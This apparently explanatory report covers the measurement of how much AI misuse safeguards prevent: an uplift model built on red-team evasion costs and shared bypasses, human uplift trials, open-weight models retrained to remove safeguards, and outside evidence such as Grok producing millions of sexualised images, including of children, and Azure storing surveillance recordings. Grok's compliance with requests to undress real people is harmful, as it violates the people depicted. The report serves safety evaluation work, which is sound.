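A red team may find that getting past a provider's safeguards takes three days. That might put off a scammer who hopes to make a few hundred dollars, but it would barely hinder someone who has been planning an attack for a year. To estimate how much harm this delay prevents, the provider also needs to know how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do when they succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in an "uplift model".

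### The uplift model

In the model, safeguards work by wasting a misuser's time. A person can spend only a limited number of days on a project, and getting requests past a filter uses up some of them. Clymer and colleagues consider novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They define an attempt as at least two weeks' work towards causing large-scale harm.

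They compare what happens if the company does not release the AI with what happens if it releases a protected version. To make this comparison, they also need to know what people could do with an unprotected version that answers every request. The values in the last column below are invented for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement | 10 |
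| D | Expected damage per success | Expert judgement | $100 million |
| T | Time a person invests in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) | Expert judgement | 100 days for everyone |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days without the AI | Expert judgement | 1% at 100 days |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after t days with the unprotected AI | Experts, using tests of what the AI can do | 0.04% × t |
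| Q | Requests per day with the unprotected AI | Experts, using the same tests | 1 |
| E(r) | Evasion cost: total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests | r days |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after t days with the protected AI | Calculated | 2% at 100 days |

Without the AI, the expected damage per year is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success, with the chance for each length of attempt weighted by how common that length is. The paper's equation has the curve for the unprotected AI in place of p_none. This appears to be a mistake, since it contradicts the paper's definitions.

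The expected damage with the protected AI has the same form, and the uplift U is the difference between the two:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

U = R(post) − R(none).

Clymer and colleagues derive p_post from the curve for the unprotected AI:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Getting r requests answered takes r/Q days with the unprotected AI, plus the time spent evading safeguards with the protected one. According to the equation, someone who has had r requests answered has the same chance of success in both cases, but reaches that point later if the AI is protected.

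In the example, 100 days with the unprotected AI give a 4 per cent chance of success, so the expected damage is 10 × $100 million × 0.04, or $40 million a year. Without the AI, it is $10 million. If evading the safeguards adds a day to each request, a request takes the user two days instead of one. He then completes 50 requests in his 100 days, which gives him the same 2 per cent chance as 50 days with the unprotected AI, and expected damage falls to $20 million. The safeguards therefore prevent $20 million of expected damage a year, though the protected AI still adds $10 million compared with having no AI.

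| Days of evasion per request | Requests answered in 100 days | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4% | $40 million | $30 million |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 33 | 1.3% | $13 million | $3 million |
| 3 | 25 | 1% | $10 million | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.8% | $8 million | −$2 million |

Most of the benefit comes from the first day a user spends evading safeguards. The second day prevents about another $7 million of damage and the third about $3 million, and by then the uplift is zero. Beyond three days, the formula puts expected damage below its level without the AI. A rational user would drop the AI and go back to a search engine, so the estimate of expected damage shouldn't fall below $10 million. Some users might not notice that the AI was wasting their time, but a provider shouldn't take credit for the damage this prevents.

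Using the average time needed to evade safeguards can also underestimate expected damage. Suppose half the users need no time to get past the safeguards and the other half need two days per request. The average is still one day, but expected damage is about $27 million instead of $20 million, because the users who get through easily do most of the harm. A provider should therefore run the calculation on the whole range of red-team results.

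### When someone shares a bypass

The table also assumes that nobody shares a way to get past the safeguards. Once someone posts one that works for any request, expected damage returns to $40 million.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a method for bypassing the safeguards. The risk rose over several months, because people who were partway through an attempt had already lost time to the safeguards. In the worked example, someone is 50 days into a 100-day attempt when the bypass appears. The first 50 days give them a 1 per cent chance of success, and the remaining 50 add 2 percentage points, for a total of 3 per cent. Only people who start after the release have the full 4 per cent chance.

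With the inputs Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk took three months to pass their limit. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time, but only because misuse attempts are slow.

### Which assumptions matter most

The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that if the model is wrong, it overestimates the risk.

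The two most important assumptions leave out ways in which AI could add to harm. The first is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Cheap expert help might tempt people to make attempts they otherwise wouldn't. If the protected AI raised the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 20, expected damage would be $40 million, the same as with 10 attempts and no safeguards. The second is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. It might also help an attacker take on a larger or better-defended target, which would increase the damage per success.

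*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids both by estimating separately how AI changes an attack's chance of success, the number of attacks and the value of the victims that attackers can reach. This requires a longer list of uncertain inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a range for the total damage. That range reflects how unsure the experts are, but it won't reveal a mistake they all share.

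Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the AI is protected. In practice, someone who needs a day to get each answer would use the AI only for questions that a search engine can't answer. If 25 of his 100 requests provided nearly all the benefit, he would spend 25 days evading the safeguards and have 75 left for the work. His chance of success would be closer to 3 per cent than 2, and the safeguards would prevent about half as much damage as the model predicts.

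The assumption that users want a fixed number of answers per day matters when the provider keeps repairing its safeguards. If the provider fixes new jailbreaks every 24 hours, a user who needs only three answers a day gets little from each jailbreak before it stops working, while a user who can ask a month's questions in one evening gets much more. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing a daily number high enough to be an upper limit.

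Whether attempts are independent of one another affects the spread of possible damage but not the average. Ten attempts that each have a 2 per cent chance of success do $20 million of expected damage either way. If they are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success in a year, and usually only one. If all ten rely on the same jailbreak and succeed or fail together, there is a 2 per cent chance of ten successes and $1 billion of damage. A government preparing for the worst year would want to know whether the attempts are linked.

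The last assumption is that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work. This is plausible for building a weapon but wrong for fraud, where one convincing message may be enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. The assumption also fits spyware firms and security agencies poorly, because the firms have professional programmers and the agencies may have contracts that let them use the model without evading safeguards.

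### The safety case and its weak points

Clymer and colleagues use the model in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The developer first argues that its AI can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route, such as writing a computer virus. It then argues that its tests and the uplift model are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. It also argues that the risk would stay below the limit for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The developer commits to keeping the safeguards in place, testing them continuously and correcting any dangerous deployment within that month.

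The main advantage of this format is that critics can identify which step they reject, which they can't do when the claim is only that safeguards are "robust". But for several steps, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment". These include the claims that the tested requests represent what misusers would ask and that the inputs to the uplift model are cautious.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that a developer who chooses the most pessimistic value for every input risks raising false alarms. The AI Security Institute, whose staff contributed to the research, presents the approach in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path and expects others to adapt it.

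The dollar figures are the least reliable part of the estimate because they scale with the number of attempts and the damage per success. If the experts cannot tell whether there are 1 or 100 attempts a year, the same red-team result implies that the safeguards prevent anywhere from $2 million to $200 million of damage. The share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is more stable. In the example, one day of evasion cuts the uplift by two-thirds, from $30 million to $10 million. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that fraction. A provider could use it to compare two versions of its safeguards without knowing those two numbers, although it would still need the success curves.

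Estimates for real models have the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that offering the public a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm, compared with a statutory benchmark of $1 billion. The calculation treats additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so any error in the estimate of existing harm carries over into the result. The paper tries values for existing harm from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

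In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference, which is based entirely on the experts' judgement, amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

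### Trials with people

Experiments can replace some of this judgement. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. The results provide direct evidence about the success curves in the model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such trials should become a standard part of safety testing. They propose a ratio as the main measure:

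U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI.

This U differs from the dollar figure in Clymer and colleagues' model. In the worked example, the ratio is 4 with the unprotected AI, 2 with one day of evasion and 1 with three days. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because different groups of researchers use the word for different questions.

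A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the size of the risk. The ratio is 5 whether AI raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent or from 10 to 50 per cent. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. That is sensible for a large trial, but in a small one the few people in the comparison group may just have been unlucky.

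They recommend testing the AI alone as well, to find out whether people add anything to its answers. They also want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Few trials have been nearly that large. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, with reported ratios from 0.94 to 2.5, and only one released its data. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had ten participants.

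Three trials published in 2026 are larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested novices with questions and programming tasks on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues) had novices write plans for mass-casualty attacks and nuclear smuggling. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used Amazon's unreleased model.

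| Trial | Novices | Result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without | As deployed |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Material uplift for radiological plans, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones | Before Amazon added specific protections |

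The laboratory trial is the most realistic test of whether people can carry out what an AI tells them. Its tasks modelled producing a virus, but used a harmless one. Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without, so the result is compatible with anything from AI making success much less likely to making it 2.6 times as likely. With the baseline from the worked example, a 2.6-fold increase would mean an uplift of about $16 million a year before safeguards. Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit. With AI, 69 per cent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without, and people with AI generally got further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

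AI had a much larger effect in the computer-based trial. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing accuracy with AI by accuracy without it, which gives about 3.5. In the one set of tasks where the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, those with AI did no better than those without. In the other tasks, AI probably helped partly by making the right source easier to find.

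The contrast between exam-style and laboratory results suggests that a provider would overestimate the danger if it used exam-style results for the success curves. But the laboratory participants used models from the summer of 2025, which are well behind today's, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case.

The attack plans fall somewhere in between, since experts judged whether each would work but nobody carried one out. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. For an estimated chance of success, a tenth of the scale is ten percentage points, so a rise from 1 to 4 per cent would not count, although it adds $30 million of expected damage a year in the worked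 example. Gupta and colleagues also applied a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks.

The laboratory trial also tested the experts whose judgement the uplift model relies on. Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27 per cent of participants to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without. Both forecasts were much too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they had seen the results and each other's answers. This is encouraging, but agreement does not show that the new estimates are accurate.

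### Has anyone varied the safeguards?

To measure what safeguards prevent, researchers would have to give some people an AI with safeguards and others the same AI without them. None of the three large trials did this.

Gupta and colleagues came closest to such an estimate. After tests showed uplift for radiological plans, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the model fell below the thresholds in follow-up testing. This before-and-after comparison is useful, but the researchers publish no figures for the retest, so readers can't tell whether the uplift disappeared or fell just below the thresholds.

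Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards as the companies had deployed them. They report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards, and conclude that these hardly hindered misuse. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention. Many of the questions were also ones that a biology student might ask, so the companies may never have meant the safeguards to block them.

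An older and much smaller trial does seem to have varied the safeguards. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic study with three groups of ten participants and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other trained only to be helpful. The study found no significant uplift, but with so few participants it could have detected only a very large difference.

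Other researchers have varied the safeguards without human participants. The AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 tests of fraud assistance on 14 models and scored whether the answers were usable and better than a basic web search. Because the models differ in ability as well as level of protection, the effect of the safeguards is hard to isolate.

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tried to separate the effects of different safeguards on biology questions. Mahato tested six combinations of AI models and added filters, and two met the target for blocking risky questions more often than similar harmless ones. In both, the whole difference came from refusals by Claude Opus itself. The added filters contributed nothing in one case and made the difference slightly smaller in the other. A company selling such a filter could easily have taken credit for the model's refusals.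 Mahato does not claim to have measured a reduction in biological risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues call for trials that compare safety measures, but the numbers required are daunting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 5 per cent succeed with an unprotected AI and the safeguards halve that, n is about 900 per group, in a laboratory, for eight weeks. A more common outcome makes the trial easier. For growing cells, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect safeguards that removed the whole advantage from AI. The researchers would also have to motivate the participants to get past the safeguards, since a volunteer on an hourly wage may give up after the first refusal.

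### Freely available models

Each of these estimates depends on what a misuser could do without the provider's AI. Increasingly, misusers could use another company's AI instead, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own equipment.

The companies that release these models can add safeguards, but users can remove them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), retraining such a model on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to make it resist misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. Nobody can monitor these copies centrally or recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass it on to many others, so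 most misusers don't need the skill to retrain a model themselves.

In the uplift model, p_none is the chance of success if this particular company does not release its AI, so it should include what people can do with other AI. Suppose a free model with its safeguards removed gives a novice a 3 per cent chance of success after 100 days. Expected damage without the company's AI is then $30 million instead of $10 million. One day of evasion per request would still reduce the chance of success with the company's AI to 2 per cent, but a rational user would switch to the free model for a 3 per cent chance. Because of this displacement, the safeguards prevent $10 million of expected damage instead of $20 million.

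The company's uplift falls from $10 million to zero, even though expected damage has risen from $20 million to $30 million. As with Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, someone else's release has improved the company's score, so the company should publish its uplift both with and without free models in the baseline.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that continues, safeguards on a leading model mainly delay harm. Suppose the best open-weight model improves steadily and takes ten months to raise a novice's chance of success from 1 to 4 per cent. A safeguard that takes a day to evade for each request would then prevent about $11 million of damage in total before it stopped having any effect. The delay may be worth more than that if governments or companies use it to prepare, for example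 by fixing the software flaws that attackers would exploit.

How much free models change the baseline depends on the type of misuse. A scammer doesn't need a leading model to write a plausible fake message from a bank, so one provider's refusals probably do little to stop him. Harder projects may need the largest open models, which take expertise and expensive hardware to run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore describes the risk from these models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. These could include a security agency, but probably not the novice with less than $30,000, unless someone else runs the model for him.

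Most trials still use a comparison group with internet access and no AI. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of AI as a whole, but it overstates what a single provider adds. Keeping AI out of this group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that some researchers limit the group to "2023 level" online resources because search engines and websites now contain so much AI-generated text. Participants may also use a chatbot at home after the session. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted to using it occasionally. Adding a third group with a free, unprotected model would avoid some of these problems and better reflect the choice a blocked misuser faces.

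## Evidence of harm outside the company

Researchers can use trials and models to estimate what people could do with an AI service, but finding out what people have done with it takes evidence from the places where the harm happens. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, call this stage of assessment "observed use". It comes after assessing whether a system can support a misuse at all and how well it does so. Besides companies' own monitoring, they list investigations and incident databases as ways to study observed use. They also warn that known cases may differ from hidden ones.

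### Who records the harm

Most outside records exist for some other purpose, such as catching criminals or refunding bank customers, so few of them mention AI.

| Record | Who makes it, and from what | What it tends to miss | Can it identify the AI provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Researchers or software, from news reports | Harm that no journalist covered | Only if the news report does |
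| Hotline | Analysts, from images that people or companies report | Private images and those nobody reports | Sometimes, if the image or its poster reveals the tool |
| Police report | Officers, from complaints and arrests | Victims who don't know or don't complain | Rarely, unless officers obtain the offender's records |
| Fraud statistics | Banks and police, from reported losses | Unreported losses, and how the scammer worked | Almost never |
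| Victim survey | Interviewers, from a sample of the public | People who don't know that someone harmed them | Almost never |
| Investigation | Journalists and campaign groups, from leaks, interviews and public posts | Whatever their sources cannot see | Often |

Incident databases follow the news closely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one whose entry on *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) is dated 6 August 2025, when the Guardian published the story, although work on the project had begun by early 2022. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about three million images in one entry. When Reuters found that the chatbot was still producing such images, the monitor added another entry, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*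 (2026). Counting entries would give these two equal weight. The database can show which kinds of misuse occur, but a rise in its entries may only mean that more journalists are writing about AI.

Fraud statistics cover a lot of harm but contain almost no information about the tools used to cause it. A pensioner who sent money to a scammer can show her bank the message and say how much she lost, but neither she nor the bank can tell whether a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one. If losses fell in the year a provider improved its filters, the cause might have been something else, such as banks delaying suspicious payments or police raiding a call centre.

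Surveys reach victims who never complained, as the household survey in Mexico City did, but respondents rarely know which tools the offender used. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) cites a UNESCO figure that 58 per cent of women worldwide have experienced gender-based violence involving technology. That category is far too broad to test any one company's safeguards.

How victims report harm also affects how it is recorded. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier audit of the social network X, in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images led to quick removals. A victim who knew this would have good reason to file a copyright complaint, and X's statistics would then count the abuse as a copyright dispute.

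### More harm or more reports

For child sexual abuse material made with AI, a hotline's count depends on three quantities:

recorded AI images = AI images in circulation × share that reaches the hotline × share that analysts recognise as AI-made.

Suppose 10,000 such images circulate, a fifth are reported to the hotline and analysts recognise a quarter of those. The hotline records 500. If a publicity campaign doubles the share reported and better training doubles the share recognised, it records 2,000 the next year, although no more images are circulating. If instead the number of images doubles but they become so realistic that analysts recognise only half the share they did before, the hotline still records 500.

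A hotline could separate these effects by testing its analysts' recognition on the same set of images each year, and by searching the same sites for the same number of hours.

AI companies' reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) do not show how much new child sexual abuse material AI produces, since most of Anthropic's reports were of known images that customers had uploaded.

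The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, avoided the reporting problem by sampling what an AI system had produced. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posts images publicly on X. According to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from late December 2025 and early January 2026. It identified 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaling up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period gives

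101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

Because the sample contained only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could widen it. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the child images in the sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Hotlines can occasionally also link abusive material to one provider. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The finding shows that the app's safeguards failed, but the app's output is private, so nobody outside xAI could sample it to estimate how often they failed.

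### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Investigators have also traced state surveillance to one provider. The best-documented case is the use of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, by Israel's Unit 8200.

In May 2025, after employees and the press raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

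On 6 August the Guardian and two partners published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The partners' version, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reported that Unit 8200 had been using a separate area of Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the article, Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls it had held on its own servers.

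By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the military had used the unit's store of calls to help plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the calls. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

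Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) objected that this affected a small subset of services for one unit and left most of the military's contract in place.

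The second review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and never opened the stored files, so at least some of the evidence was in records the company already held. The earlier reviewers may have missed it because nobody had yet told them which unit, country and kind of data to look for. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

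Microsoft's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the findings unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the data's contents remained unexamined and that the report did not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. A month earlier, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings.

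Although this evidence is unusually detailed, nobody outside the military can say how many people it arrested or killed with the help of the stored calls. The sources disagreed about how much the unit needed Microsoft. Some said military servers could not hold so much data, while another said buying servers would have been much cheaper.

### Indicators that would have looked healthy

Microsoft has not published a full set of process indicators for this customer. Its own statements nevertheless suggest how several indicators would have looked.

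| Indicator | Likely reading | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms forbid mass surveillance | Yes | Microsoft did not check what the customer stored |
| Human rights assessments take place | Regularly, often by outside experts | A general assessment need not examine one customer's use |
| The company investigates allegations | Yes, with outside help | The first reviewers found nothing |
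| Violations found by May 2025 | None | The surveillance project was years old |
| Time from the Guardian's report to a formal review | 9 days | The unit moved its data within days |

Microsoft would have done badly on an indicator such as the share of military and intelligence customers whose use of the service an independent party could verify. It had good privacy reasons for not reading customers' files, but it could have looked for warning signs without opening them. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli staff knew the unit had run out of server space and wanted to store audio. A company could require a special review whenever an intelligence agency asks for space to store audio, without anyone listening to the calls.

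Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argues that years of reporting on the occupation had already given the company ample reason to check more closely. Microsoft has since promised stronger reviews before national security contracts, closer oversight of security clearances, periodic reviews of its policies, clearer guidance for staff, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns about how customers use its technology. None of these measures would show how many people a customer has under surveillance. The employee channel may be the most useful, since insiders were among the reporters' sources.

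Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the Guardian's story. By then the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the Guardian. If the transfer went ahead, the cutoff did not help the people on the recordings.

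### Counting Grok's images

The Grok case is easier to measure because the misuse was public. X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger and colleagues obtained totals from a company that collects X posts. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days.

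The New York Times ran two AI models on a sample of 525,000 Grok images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. From this sample, it estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised, which is 65 per cent, or about three million across all the images.

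Chance explains very little of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error below one percentage point. Different definitions probably explain most of it. The newspaper counted only women and aimed to be conservative, whereas CCDH counted men, women and children and included people in swimwear. CCDH's definition is based on what an image shows, so it cannot establish whether the person consented. The OECD's software-written summary nevertheless describes all three million images as non-consensual.

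Estimates that were not based on Grok's total output were much lower. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it watched on 31 December. Engadget converts CCDH's estimate to 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days. The surge was only starting on 31 December, but much of the difference is probably because Copyleaks counted only the images it observed, while CCDH scaled up its estimate to cover everything Grok posted.

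### After the restrictions

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

The European non-profit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images from the week around New Year for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of them. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 per cent. Such a large fall in two weeks is good evidence that something changed, but the cause is uncertain. X announced the second restriction only on the last day of the new sample. Its engineers may have installed the safeguards earlier, or the craze may have been fading. The mix of users also changed, with verified accounts making 22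 per cent of the images before the payment rule and virtually all of them afterwards. If paying users had always asked for fewer such images, the share would have fallen even if Grok had fulfilled every request.

Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March. They used ten accounts to collect recent Grok conversations at random times, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse, and a person who reviewed all of them confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Intimate fakes of real people made up 3.05 per cent of the conversations if those 57 are included, and 2.94 per cent if they are not.

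| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December – about 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
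| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics figures in the table count the same thing, so the table does not show a fall from 65 to 3 per cent. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request about a real person, which would have given a lower figure in January as well. They have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot determine whether abuse rose or fell.

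Their results do show that the restrictions were far from complete. X had promised to stop anyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing, but about 42 per cent of the confirmed conversations included a request to remove clothes or expose more skin. Nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so closing their accounts might have prevented about 300 cases if those users had not come back.

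The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit images. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that such material was still there. Some users may have moved from X to the app, where outside groups cannot count what they make.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

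A fall in harm is evidence that a safeguard worked only if the study establishes what changed and when, includes a comparison group, records harm the same way throughout, and checks whether the harm moved elsewhere.

Without an exact date, researchers cannot tell whether the fall came before or after the safeguard. X's two restrictions came less than a week apart, so their effects would be hard to separate even with perfect data.

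The comparison group shows what would have happened without the safeguard. It should be exposed to the same trends and news but not to the safeguard itself. For Grok, researchers might use requests for sexualised images on another service that made no changes at the time. Suppose abusive images on Grok's X account fell from 1,000 a day to 200, while those on the other service fell from 500 to 300 as the craze passed. Without the restriction, Grok's would probably also have fallen by 40 per cent, to 600, so the safeguard would have prevented 400 images a day. If users also made 150 more a day in Grok's app than expected, the net reduction would be 250 a day, less than a third of the apparent 800.

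Stable recording means keeping the same definition, sampling method and access throughout. X has made this difficult. Fontana and colleagues applied for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public platform data to study systemic risks. X refused, and they instead used a method that probably broke its rules. *Sexualized images on X*, by Marsh, says that the company also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit. A provider that wants credit for its safeguards has a good reason to keep such access open.

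No study of Grok or Microsoft meets all four conditions, and apparently no study of any other AI provider's safeguards does either. AI Forensics measured repeatedly and could roughly date the change, but it had no comparison group and did not count displaced users. Fontana and colleagues measured carefully, but only after the change.

### The closest study

The closest study is Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), which examines whether activity fell on the forum 4chan and two unnamed sites after two events in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down.

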